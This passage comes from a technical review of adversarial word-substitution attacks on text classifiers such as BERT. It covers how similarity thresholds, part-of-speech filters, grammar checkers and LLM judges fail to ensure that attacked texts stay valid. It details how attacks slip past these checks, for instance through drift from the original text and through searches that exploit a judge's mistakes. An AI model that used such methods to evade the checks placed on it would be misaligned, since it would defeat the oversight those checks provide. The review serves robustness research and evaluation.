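| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

BAE has the highest original success rate of the five attacks but ends up with the lowest. A2T, which has the most constraints, moves from lowest to highest.

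The human figures call for some caution because the raters were five of the paper's own authors, and the paper gives neither the number of texts they rated nor the score at which a text counted as valid. The BAE attack in this table also seems much looser than the one Hauser and colleagues ran, which succeeded on only 31.5% of Yelp reviews. The table's BAE texts had an average sentence similarity of 0.869, below BAE's usual minimum of 0.936.

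About 18% of TextFooler's successes survive, compared with the 4% that Hauser and colleagues estimated. The higher figure is still below the 24% ceiling, so clustering of good substitutions could explain it. Different raters and a different cutoff could also explain it.

Discarding invalid texts after an attack ends makes a model look more robust than it is. TextFooler stops at its first success, so if a judge then rejects that text, the attack may have missed a valid one. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a small language model they had trained to imitate GPT-4's ratings. On film reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT 93.9% of the time, but this fell to 16.0% when they discarded every altered text that the small model scored below 3. When the attack rejected such texts during the search and continued, it succeeded 58.0% of the time.

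### Why the figures for TextFooler disagree

People label TextFooler's texts correctly 85.9% of the time, which is consistent with only 4% of its attacks being valid, because the two figures measure different things.

| Study | What people saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One review, about 20 words | Its class | 92% same as original |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | One review, at most 50 words | Positive or negative | 85.9% correct |
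| Jin and colleagues | Altered text and original | Similar or not | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Altered text and original | Meaning preserved | 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Both texts, changes marked | Closeness in meaning | 18% of successes valid |
| Hauser and colleagues | Short fragments, change highlighted | Meaning preserved | 24% of substitutions valid, so about 4% of attacks |

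The wording of the question accounts for much of the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants labeled TextFooler's reviews almost as well as the originals, but the same group rated how well its output preserved meaning at 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how a review can keep its label while its meaning changes. TextFooler alone changed "This is the greatest movie ever" to "This is the worst movie ever", which reverses the label. With their judge in place, it wrote "This is the noblest movie ever", which is still positive, but few people would say that it means the same as the original.

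The amount of text people see also affects their judgments. Someone who reads a whole review can follow it without noticing an odd word, while a worker who sees a short fragment with one word highlighted has little else to look at. Hauser and colleagues expect that people asked whether two long documents are similar will often agree without checking the details, so they consider it essential to show the changed passages. I'd add that highlighting has the opposite bias, because people don't normally read reviews with the suspicious words marked.

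Text length affects the two kinds of figure in opposite ways. A longer review has more unchanged words to convey the sentiment, so the label is easier to keep. But TextFooler also changes more words in a longer text, which makes it almost impossible to meet the rule that every substitution must be valid. On AG News, the attack replaces 22% of the words in texts that average 43 words, or about nine. If each substitution independently has a 24% chance of being valid, all nine will be valid about three times in a million. Even if people accepted 90% of substitutions, only 39% of nine-word attacks would pass.

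The choice of standard greatly changes a robustness score. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 percentage points. If 86% of those successes count as valid, the accuracy under attack is about 22%. If 18% count, it is about 73%, and if 4% count, it is about 83%. These estimates are rough because the human ratings come from other texts and other target models, and the last two also leave out valid texts that a longer search might have found. The 22% figure, still a very poor score, is the most relevant of the three to the narrow question of whether the classifier gets sentiment right.

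### Where small changes matter more

Fact-checking leaves much less room for rewording than film reviews do, because there are many ways to say that a film is good. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest called InCrediblAE, in which six teams altered texts to fool misinformation classifiers. The contest's automatic score rewarded changing the classifier's answer while staying close to the original in spelling and meaning. Closeness in meaning was measured with BLEURT, a model trained to compare sentences.

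The organizers then had people check 100 successful attacks from each team on the fact-checking task, in which the classifier predicts whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim. One contestant and one organizer judged whether each altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense, and another organizer settled disagreements.

| Team | Main method | Average BLEURT score | Meaning preserved, according to people |
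|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Character and word replacement | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike characters and split words | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Words proposed by a language model | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Several word-substitution attacks in turn | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | BeamAttack | 0.84 | 7% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners came first and second in the contest's overall automatic ranking, but second to last and last in the human evaluation. SINAI came first in the human evaluation but last in the automatic ranking, largely because its attacks succeeded less often.

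*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes TextTrojaners' attack, which works on several partly altered versions of a text at once, replacing words with a language model's suggestions or deleting them. From the versions that fool the classifier, it picks the one with the highest BLEURT score. Human judges found that 7% of the sampled texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to the language model, which proposes words that fit the context but may be antonyms of the original. They suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. Their abstract describes the attack as preserving semantic similarity, but this is true only by the automatic measure.

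The 7% shouldn't be applied to other tasks. The organizers chose fact-checking for the human evaluation because small edits matter so much there. Changing 1990 to 1991 can turn a true claim into a false one, while it leaves a film review practically intact. The high scores for lookalike characters also don't show that readers would trust such texts. The organizers point out that strangely shaped letters may put readers off, which the evaluation didn't measure.

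### Language models as validity judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and the table of corrected success rates is decent evidence that a language model could do the rating instead. GPT-4's figures are within seven percentage points of the human ones for all five attacks, and TextFooler and BAE have the lowest rates in both sets.

Agreement on individual texts is weaker. GPT-4 gave the same score as people 72% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take the second figure as evidence of high credibility, but one point is a lot on a five-point scale. For TextFooler's attack on BERT with film reviews, raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 reduces the success rate from 50.3% to 16.0%. A judge that always scored one point too high would be within one point of people every time and still report about three times as many successes.

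The small model that imitates GPT-4 matched the human scores exactly 86% of the time, more often than GPT-4 itself did. But some of the scores Zhou and colleagues print are questionable. One review calls a film "far more witty than it is wise", and an attack changed this to "not more funny than it is wise". The altered version got a 3, which passes at a cutoff of 3, although it contradicts the original.

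It's hard to say how good a judge should be without knowing how well people agree with each other. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the fact-checking contest, the first two annotators had a kappa of 0.52. If two judges each labeled half the texts "preserved" and half "changed", they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on 76%. So people often disagree about whether a text keeps its meaning, and no judge can match all of them.

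Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, rephrased questions about a document to make language models answer unfaithfully. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to check that each rephrased question and its original implied each other. Two people applied the same criteria to 150 examples, and their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.680 and 0.639. Both values are higher than the 0.52 between people in the contest, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and neither value measures whether the two people agreed with each other.

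Some of the paper's sample attacks are also doubtful. One changes a question about "the total number of shares" of a company's stock to "the total number per share", which is a different question. Newer and larger models may well be stricter.

A judge is least reliable when an attack is searching for texts that the judge will accept, because the search tries many candidates and keeps any that pass, including those accepted by mistake. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. When they built their small model into four attacks with a cutoff of 3, the attacks succeeded on 52.3% of film reviews by the small model's standard but 37.8% by GPT-4's, so GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of the texts that the small model had accepted. Anyone who uses a model as a constraint should therefore have people, or at least a different model, check a sample of the texts it accepts.

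## Similarity thresholds for words and sentences

To check whether a candidate text keeps the original meaning, most published attacks compute a similarity score and reject the candidate if the score falls below a threshold. TextFooler does this twice, first for the new word and then for the sentence around it. Both scores come from the cosine similarity of two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

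Cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

The word check compares the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes how to make these vectors by adjusting ordinary embeddings of 76,427 common words using 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms. Each word has less than one listed synonym on average, so many words' neighbors probably still depend mostly on shared contexts. Each word has only one vector, so a pair of words gets the same score in every text.

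Some attacks limit the distance between word vectors instead. Morris and colleagues show that for vectors of length 1, this is equivalent to setting a minimum cosine similarity, because $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$. GeneticAttack, an early attack that searches with a genetic algorithm, requires a cosine of at least 0.75, which equals a squared distance of at most 0.5. That 0.5 could easily be confused with TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.5, which is much looser.

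TextFooler checks sentence similarity with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). It encodes only a 15-word window around the changed word, because replacing one word barely changes the vector of a long text.

TextFooler's sentence threshold of 0.878 sometimes appears as 0.841, which is the same limit expressed as angular similarity, the measure TextAttack uses. Angular similarity is $1 - \theta/\pi$ for an angle of $\theta$ radians, and here $\theta = 0.5$.

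### Thresholds that match human judgment

Morris and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether the changes made by TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten workers rated each pair of texts, shown side by side with the differences highlighted. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for a valid change.

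They then looked for thresholds that would bring the ratings up to 4. For words, they had people rate pairs of words, compared the average ratings at different cosine similarities, and chose 0.9. Using that threshold, they generated texts at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 texts at each. On average, people agreed that the texts produced at 0.98 preserved the meaning.

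The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search method but applies these two thresholds and a grammar checker. In the table, MR is the set of film reviews averaging 20 words, and MNLI is a more varied counterpart of SNLI. The last two columns show TFAdjusted's success rate with one of the similarity checks removed.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | No word check | No sentence check |
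|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The success rate fell from 85–95% for TextFooler to 5–15% for TFAdjusted. For a model with 86% clean accuracy on MR, accuracy under attack would rise from about 12% to about 77%. Judges also found TFAdjusted's altered reviews harder to tell from real ones, succeeding 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler's. Guessing would give 50%. A more thorough search method raised TFAdjusted's success rate on MR only slightly, to 12.0%.

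The word check restricts the attack most. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though the strict sentence threshold still applied. Removing the sentence check raised success to 45.0%, while removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points on any dataset. These figures measure how much each check limits the attack, but not whether it rejects the right candidates, because a filter that rejected most candidates at random would also lower the success rate.

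The 0.98 threshold also applies to a particular encoder. Morris and colleagues used a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity, rather than USE. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) ran TFAdjusted with USE, and it succeeded on 0.3% of the same kind of short film review. They attacked RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which may explain some of the gap from 10.6%. But the similarity measure clearly matters, because replacing USE with another measure, BERTScore, raised the success rate to 5.7% against the same target model.

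### Drift away from the original

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence similarity check is much weaker than its threshold suggests. After each word change, the check compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift away from the original in small steps.

A cosine threshold of 0.878 allows an angle of 0.5 radians per step. If every step went in the same direction, two changes to the same passage could move it 1 radian from the original, a cosine of 0.54, and three could move it 1.5 radians, a cosine of 0.07. The check would allow this, although real substitutions won't all go in exactly the same direction.

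Jin and colleagues describe the similarity check as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode and TextAttack's code both compare each candidate with the current version. Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by running TextFooler against BERT with different settings.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
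|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The first two rows show that a check that uses the previous version hardly constrains the attack. Jin and colleagues also found a small effect when they removed the check in their own test. BERT's accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, compared with the 74.5 points it had already lost to the attack with the check in place.

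Comparing with the original text at the same threshold cuts the attack's success rate on AG News from 85% to 25%. Since BERT's clean accuracy is 94.6%, its accuracy under attack rises from about 14% to about 71%, even though the model, the substitution set and both thresholds are unchanged.

The effect is smaller on Yelp, probably because attacks there need fewer changes and so have less room to drift from the original text. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on training texts, 26% of the adversarial examples for Yelp differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% for AG News.

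Hauser and colleagues consider even the settings in the last rows "not particularly strong", and conclude that BERT is much more robust than papers on attacks suggest. The figures support this conclusion for substitutions like TextFooler's. However, the stricter thresholds are educated guesses based on ratings of single substitutions, so some of the remaining successful attacks may still be invalid, and some of those ruled out may have been valid.

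### Wrong senses and inflected forms

Raising a threshold improves an attack's output only if valid changes tend to score higher than invalid ones. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether this is true of counter-fitted word vectors. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items and used WordNet to find several types of substitute for each. They counted only synonyms that matched the word's sense in context as valid. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is valid, but "urge" is not, because it is a synonym of "recommend" only in another sense.

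They then measured how well a similarity threshold separates right-sense synonyms from each of the other types. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes both across all thresholds. A perfect filter has an AUPR of 1, and random guessing has an AUPR of about 0.5 if the two types are equally common.

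| Type to separate from right-sense synonyms | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The word check is good at catching antonyms and unrelated words, though the antonym result may be somewhat inflated because counter-fitting and Chiang and Lee's test both use antonyms from WordNet. The check is only a little better than chance at catching synonyms in the wrong sense, as expected when every word has a single vector. "Urge" has the same similarity to "recommend" in a film review as in travel advice, so no threshold can accept the substitution in one and reject it in the other.

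An AUPR below 0.5 for other forms of the same word means that these forms tend to score higher than real synonyms. A stricter threshold therefore pushes an attack toward changes such as "recommend" to "recommends". In attacks on BERT with AG News, Chiang and Lee found that such changes made up 5% of TextFooler's substitutions but 43% of TFAdjusted's. The share of synonyms with the right sense rose from 0.8% to only 4.3%. In one example, TFAdjusted changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

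Chiang and Lee treat these changes as mostly invalid because they are usually ungrammatical. The people who rated TFAdjusted's output for Morris and colleagues mostly agreed that it preserved the meaning. Both findings can hold, because a wrong verb ending breaks a grammar constraint but usually leaves the meaning clear. In one example, TFAdjusted flips BERT's prediction on "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive by changing "film" to "films". The review is just as negative as before, so BERT has made a real mistake, but the change that caused it is not a synonym substitution.

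### What sentence encoders miss

A sentence encoder processes a word together with its context, so it could detect when a substitute has the wrong sense. To test this, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in AG News texts with substitutes of a single type, and compared the result with the original using USE. Antonyms reduced the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and whether the synonyms had the right sense made little difference. Even with random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. The scores for different types overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate the valid changes from the invalid ones.

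In an example from Herel and colleagues, USE gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" but only 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty". TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 accepts both changes, and any threshold that rejects "bad" also rejects "tasty". Herel and colleagues attribute these scores to the encoder's training, much of which consists of predicting text from its context. This gives opposites similar vectors, as in ordinary word embeddings.

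TextFooler's word-similarity check can catch antonyms that the sentence encoder misses. BAE has no such check, which helps explain why people rated its substitutions poorly despite its high sentence-similarity threshold.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* argues that an attack may appear to succeed because of an error by the similarity model. In one case, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", with a USE similarity of 0.93. The classifier had to decide whether the sentence followed from another one about two bearded men sitting side by side. It correctly changed its answer, but this would be counted as a classifier error. In a test on sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in, USE scored a random synonym version above a random antonym version only about 64% of the time.

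The same paper also gives some evidence in favor of USE. At any given threshold, attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as attempts to insert antonyms while keeping the similarity high, which suggests that most successful attacks expose real classifier errors. However, the antonym attack had to change at least three words, while the attack on classifiers could stop after one. The antonym attack also left out other invalid changes, such as wrong-sense synonyms, so the comparison probably makes USE look more reliable than it is.

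Better general-purpose encoders don't necessarily make better filters. Chiang and Lee repeated their test with all-mpnet-base-v2, then the best model in a popular library of sentence encoders, and still couldn't separate valid from invalid changes. Two smaller models fine-tuned on human similarity ratings did better with antonyms. Negation is a related problem, which *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls negation blindness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a newer encoder. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research funding gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

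Cosine similarity itself may be part of the problem. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared words inside several language models. In one of them, Pythia, synonyms were slightly closer together than antonyms at the input layer, but this difference disappeared in later layers. The researchers could still detect such relations in specific internal activations. A model may therefore represent the difference between a synonym and an antonym even when the overall similarity of its vectors doesn't show it, which is a reason to train a filter to detect that difference instead of relying on a similarity threshold.

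### Valid changes that strict thresholds reject

Hauser and colleagues object that TFAdjusted's thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 also reject many valid changes. In their survey, people were more likely to accept substitutions with higher word and sentence similarity, but they accepted some below these thresholds.

A threshold set by average ratings can exclude good substitutions along with bad ones. Suppose people accept 40% of the word pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and firmly reject the rest. The average rating falls short of "agree", so the threshold is set above 0.8 and all of these pairs are excluded, including the good 40%. Morris and colleagues print results for ten randomly chosen film reviews. TextFooler found an adversarial example for nine of them and TFAdjusted for one. One of TextFooler's successes changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which should be excluded. Another changed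 "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which arguably keeps the meaning. TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for either review.

Human ratings from Herel and colleagues suggest that strict thresholds can exclude many adversarial examples that people would accept. Five people rated pairs of texts from 1 to 4 for similarity in meaning, and a pair passed if its average was at least 2.5. On short film reviews, TextFooler with USE had a success rate of 96.4%, or 41.5% after correcting for the texts that people rejected. TFAdjusted with USE, the strict version, succeeded on 0.3%, so it missed nearly all of the adversarial examples that these raters would have accepted. The raters were told to ignore typos and grammatical errors, and a stricter standard would have shrunk the gap.

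Very strict thresholds can make a model look more robust than it is, because a high score may only mean that the thresholds ruled out almost every change the attack could have made.

TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends basing thresholds on human evaluation. This is better than copying a threshold from an earlier attack, but researchers would have to repeat the evaluation for each new encoder and probably for texts of a very different length.

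Herel and colleagues instead used an encoder that averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers, each trained on labeled data for a task such as sentiment or emotion. It scores "so good" and "so bad" at 0.63 and "so good" and "so tasty" at 0.95, so a threshold can separate the two pairs. With this encoder, TextFooler's success on short film reviews fell from 96.4% to 89.0%, but its success after human checking rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. On Yelp, the human-checked rate rose from 7.2% to 36.7%, the largest gain on any of the four datasets. One of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, so the encoder may do less well on subjects its classifiers haven't covered.

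## Part-of-speech and grammar checks

Strict similarity thresholds favor substitutions that change only a word's ending, which often breaks the grammar. An attack that is supposed to produce grammatical text therefore needs a separate check. Some attacks compare the new word's part of speech with the old word's, and some run a grammar checker on the whole text.

### How the filter works in TextFooler

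A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. It needs the surrounding words because many English words belong to more than one class ("film" is a noun in "see the film" and a verb in "film the scene"). TextFooler keeps a candidate replacement only if it has the same tag as the original word. Jin and colleagues added this step to keep the grammar mostly intact, and gave the same reason for not replacing stop words.

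TextAttack's part-of-speech filter, adapted from TextFooler's code, is loose because by default it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. In one of TextFooler's failures, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". To check such a change, the filter tags "biking" in context, using up to four words before it and up to three after it, then puts "motorcycle" in the same place and tags that. The change passes even if the tagger correctly labels "biking" as a verb and "motorcycle" as a noun.

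The default tags are also coarse, with one class for all verbs, whatever their tense or person, and one for all common nouns, singular or plural. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The substitution passes the filter because both words are verbs, but "testify" has the wrong ending for "one man", can't take "money" as its object, and is a synonym for a different sense of "show".

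By default, the filter also tags each new word within the original text, even if the attack has already replaced some of its neighbors, so it never checks the new words together. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "which forces us to confront what's possible" in a review to "which vigour we to confronted what's possible". It replaced the verb "forces" with a noun and "us" with another pronoun, and changed only the tense of "confront".

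Replacing a single word can also change the tags a tagger gives to other words in the sentence. Fazla and colleagues compared the tags of original and altered texts in 6,503 successful BeamAttack examples. A single substitution changed five tags in one text and eight in another. TextAttack's filter checks only the tag of the word that the attack replaced.

### What a stricter filter costs the attack

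Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler without its importance ranking and without its sentence-similarity check, but not without its part-of-speech filter. The closest thing to an ablation of that filter is in *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020), which presents a similar attack using the same kind of counter-fitted vectors. The attack is decision-based, meaning it uses only the model's chosen label. Saxena ran it once with coarse part-of-speech tags and once with fine ones, which distinguish singular from plural nouns and past from present verbs.

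| Target model | Dataset | Success, coarse tags | Success, fine tags | Queries, coarse tags | Queries, fine tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MR | 53.2% | 49.2% | 190 | 159 |
| BERT | IMDB | 65.0% | 62.3% | 1,720 | 1,507 |
| Recurrent network | MR | 76.6% | 73.7% | 123 | 107 |
| Recurrent network | IMDB | 64.0% | 61.9% | 1,918 | 1,651 |
| Convolutional network | MR | 75.8% | 73.5% | 133 | 113 |
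| Convolutional network | IMDB | 80.6% | 78.9% | 1,369 | 1,230 |
| Google's language service | MR | 78.3% | 78.3% | 127 | 110 |

The fine tags lowered the attack's success rate by at most four percentage points. They cut the number of queries by 10% to 16%, because the attack had fewer candidates to try. BERT's accuracy under attack on MR rose from 42.3% to 45.9%, a small change compared with the effect of the similarity thresholds.

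Human judges rated the grammar of 100 altered MR reviews at 4.1 out of 5 with coarse tags and 4.3 with fine tags, compared with 4.5 for the originals. The other ratings barely differed between the two kinds of tags. The judges' labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time with coarse tags and 93% with fine ones, and they rated similarity in meaning at 0.86 and 0.88 out of 1. Saxena concludes that fine tags improve the grammar but add little to readers' understanding, and recommends choosing tags by how grammatical the text needs to be.

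In one example, the attack replaced "laughs" in "she may not be real, but the laughs are" with "kidding" when the filter used coarse part-of-speech tags, and with "chuckles" when it used fine ones. But even with fine tags, the filter let the attack change "falsehoods pile up" to "falsehoods heaps up" and "stifling" to "stifle" in another review, probably because the tagger mislabeled some of these words.

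*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) describes ToxicTrap, an attack that rewrites abusive posts so that a classifier labels them harmless. In a tweet about a band's arena tour, the attack replaced a vulgar adjective with the noun "bollocks" when it ran without a part-of-speech filter, and with "lousy" when it ran with one. The classifier's score was about the same for both versions (0.911 and 0.906), so in this case the filter improved the grammar without weakening the attack.

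An attack can also preserve part of speech without a filter for it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes an attack that penalizes text that is not fluent or not similar to the original. Its replacements tended to have the same part of speech as the original words, although the attack did not explicitly require this. Without the fluency penalty, the output tended to contain nonsense words.

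### LanguageTool

LanguageTool is a free, open-source proofreading program. It has thousands of handwritten rules for English, such as one that requires the base form of a verb after "can't". It also uses statistics to find unusual sequences of words and a language model to find commonly confused words.

TextAttack's LanguageTool constraint counts the errors in the original and altered texts, and rejects the altered text if it has more than the allowed number of extra errors, which is zero by default. Because it compares only the totals, an attack could introduce a new error and still pass if another of its changes removed an old one.

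Morris and colleagues first used LanguageTool to inspect the output of existing attacks. It found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The gap is partly due to GeneticAttack's stricter word-similarity threshold and its use of a language model to screen out unlikely wording. For TextFooler, the share ranged from 20.1% on MNLI to 61.2% on Yelp, where the texts are much longer and the attack changes far more words in each.

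Seven types of error were at least 11 times as common in the altered texts as in the originals. The counts in the table cover 3,115 texts from both attacks combined.

| Error | Example from an altered text | In originals | In altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "can't", "didn't" and similar words | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
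| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| Pronoun followed directly by an "-ing" form | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" and similar pronouns | "they does" | 7 | 78 |
| Noun directly after a pronoun | "it game like" | 6 | 73 |
| Missing verb after "can" and similar words | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |

People rarely make these mistakes. The original texts contain 67, compared with 1,054 after the attacks. A coarse part-of-speech filter allows most of them, such as a verb with the wrong ending or a noun in place of a verb.

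### The grammar check in TFAdjusted

TFAdjusted, the version of TextFooler with much stricter similarity thresholds, also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error. Morris and colleagues measured how much this limits the attack by removing only the grammar check.

| Dataset | Success with all checks | Success without the grammar check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5.3% | 5.8% | 0.5 points |
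| MR | 10.6% | 11.6% | 1.0 points |
| IMDB | 13.9% | 15.0% | 1.1 points |
| MNLI | 14.3% | 15.4% | 1.1 points |
| SNLI | 7.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 points |

(The MNLI baseline is 14.3% in this test but 14.8% in their main results.) Removing either similarity check had a much larger effect.

A small difference could mean that the similarity thresholds had already excluded most ungrammatical texts, that LanguageTool missed many of the remaining ones, or that the attack usually found another substitute when LanguageTool rejected one. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how much LanguageTool would limit the original TextFooler, whose looser thresholds allow many more grammatical errors.

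Morris and colleagues write that TFAdjusted cannot introduce grammatical errors because LanguageTool checks every change, and they list the attack's error rate as 0% on every dataset. This is true only of errors that LanguageTool detects. They note that the MR reviews are hard for a rule-based checker to parse because the text is all lowercase and already split into separate words and punctuation marks.

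### How many errors LanguageTool misses

Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted's output was full of wrong verb endings and suspected that LanguageTool couldn't detect them. To test this, they changed the verbs in 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors. Third-person singular verbs took their base form ("wins" became "win"), past-tense verbs took the "-ing" form, and all other verbs took the third-person singular form. On average, this made 4.37 verbs per text wrong, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors.

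LanguageTool flagged no errors in "IBM to hires even more new workers" or "the computes giant plans to has its biggest headcount since 1991". It has a rule about verb forms after "to", which caught "want to knew" in the earlier study, but the rule evidently misses some errors of that type.

If each reported error corresponds to one broken verb, LanguageTool detects about 22% of them (0.97 out of 4.37). The check rejects a text for a single new error, so attacks that change few words are the hardest to catch. If detections were independent, about a third of texts with 4.37 broken verbs would pass, compared with 78% of texts with only one. The attack also tries many candidates and keeps only those that pass, so its output will contain a disproportionate share of the errors that LanguageTool misses. Chiang and Lee say that TFAdjusted exposes a weakness in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier.

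Dyrmishi and colleagues compared LanguageTool with human readers. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of their adversarial texts, while people who saw the altered text next to its original said the attack had added errors in 40.6%. The readers may have counted some odd word choices as grammatical errors. Readers' weak English doesn't seem to explain the gap, because native and bilingual speakers reported added errors most often (45.0%) and people with limited proficiency least often (31.7%).

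Readers saw added grammatical errors in 50.5% of TextFooler's texts, despite its part-of-speech filter. CLARE, an attack that hides a word and has a language model fill the gap, had the lowest rate, at 16.4%. But people labeled only 55.4% of CLARE's texts correctly, so it preserved grammar better but often lost the original sentiment.

### Whether bad grammar makes readers suspicious

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked people about the grammar of texts shown without their originals, and people reported errors in 38.9% of them. This can't be compared with the 40.6%, because the two questions used different sets of texts. The paper reports no positive link between perceived errors and suspicion. People suspected a computer of altering 44.6% of the texts listed as having errors and 73.0% of those listed as having none.

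A simpler explanation may be that the analysis reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant the grammar was good. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, people were actually more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, as one would expect.

Two other results in the paper also suggest that the answers to this question were reversed. Across the nine attacks, the share of texts with errors according to this question has a correlation of −0.91 with the share in which people saw added errors. The correlation should be positive even if the two shares come from different texts, because attacks that add more errors should produce more texts that contain them. The paper also reports that people saw fewer errors when more words had changed, while LanguageTool found more. The study is therefore weak evidence that grammar doesn't affect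 suspicion. The 40.6% comes from a separate question about whether the attack introduced errors, so this problem doesn't affect it.

### What a grammar check can certify

A text passes the LanguageTool check if the program detects no more errors in it than in the original. This check helps screen out badly damaged text, but it doesn't establish that the text is grammatical. Chiang and Lee recommend testing a checker on the kind of abnormal sentences that attacks produce before relying on it as a constraint. Their test is easy to repeat with any checker, including TextAttack's alternative, a model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English.

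Part-of-speech and grammar checks also don't test whether an edit preserves meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review keeps the part of speech and introduces no grammatical errors, so it passes both kinds of check.

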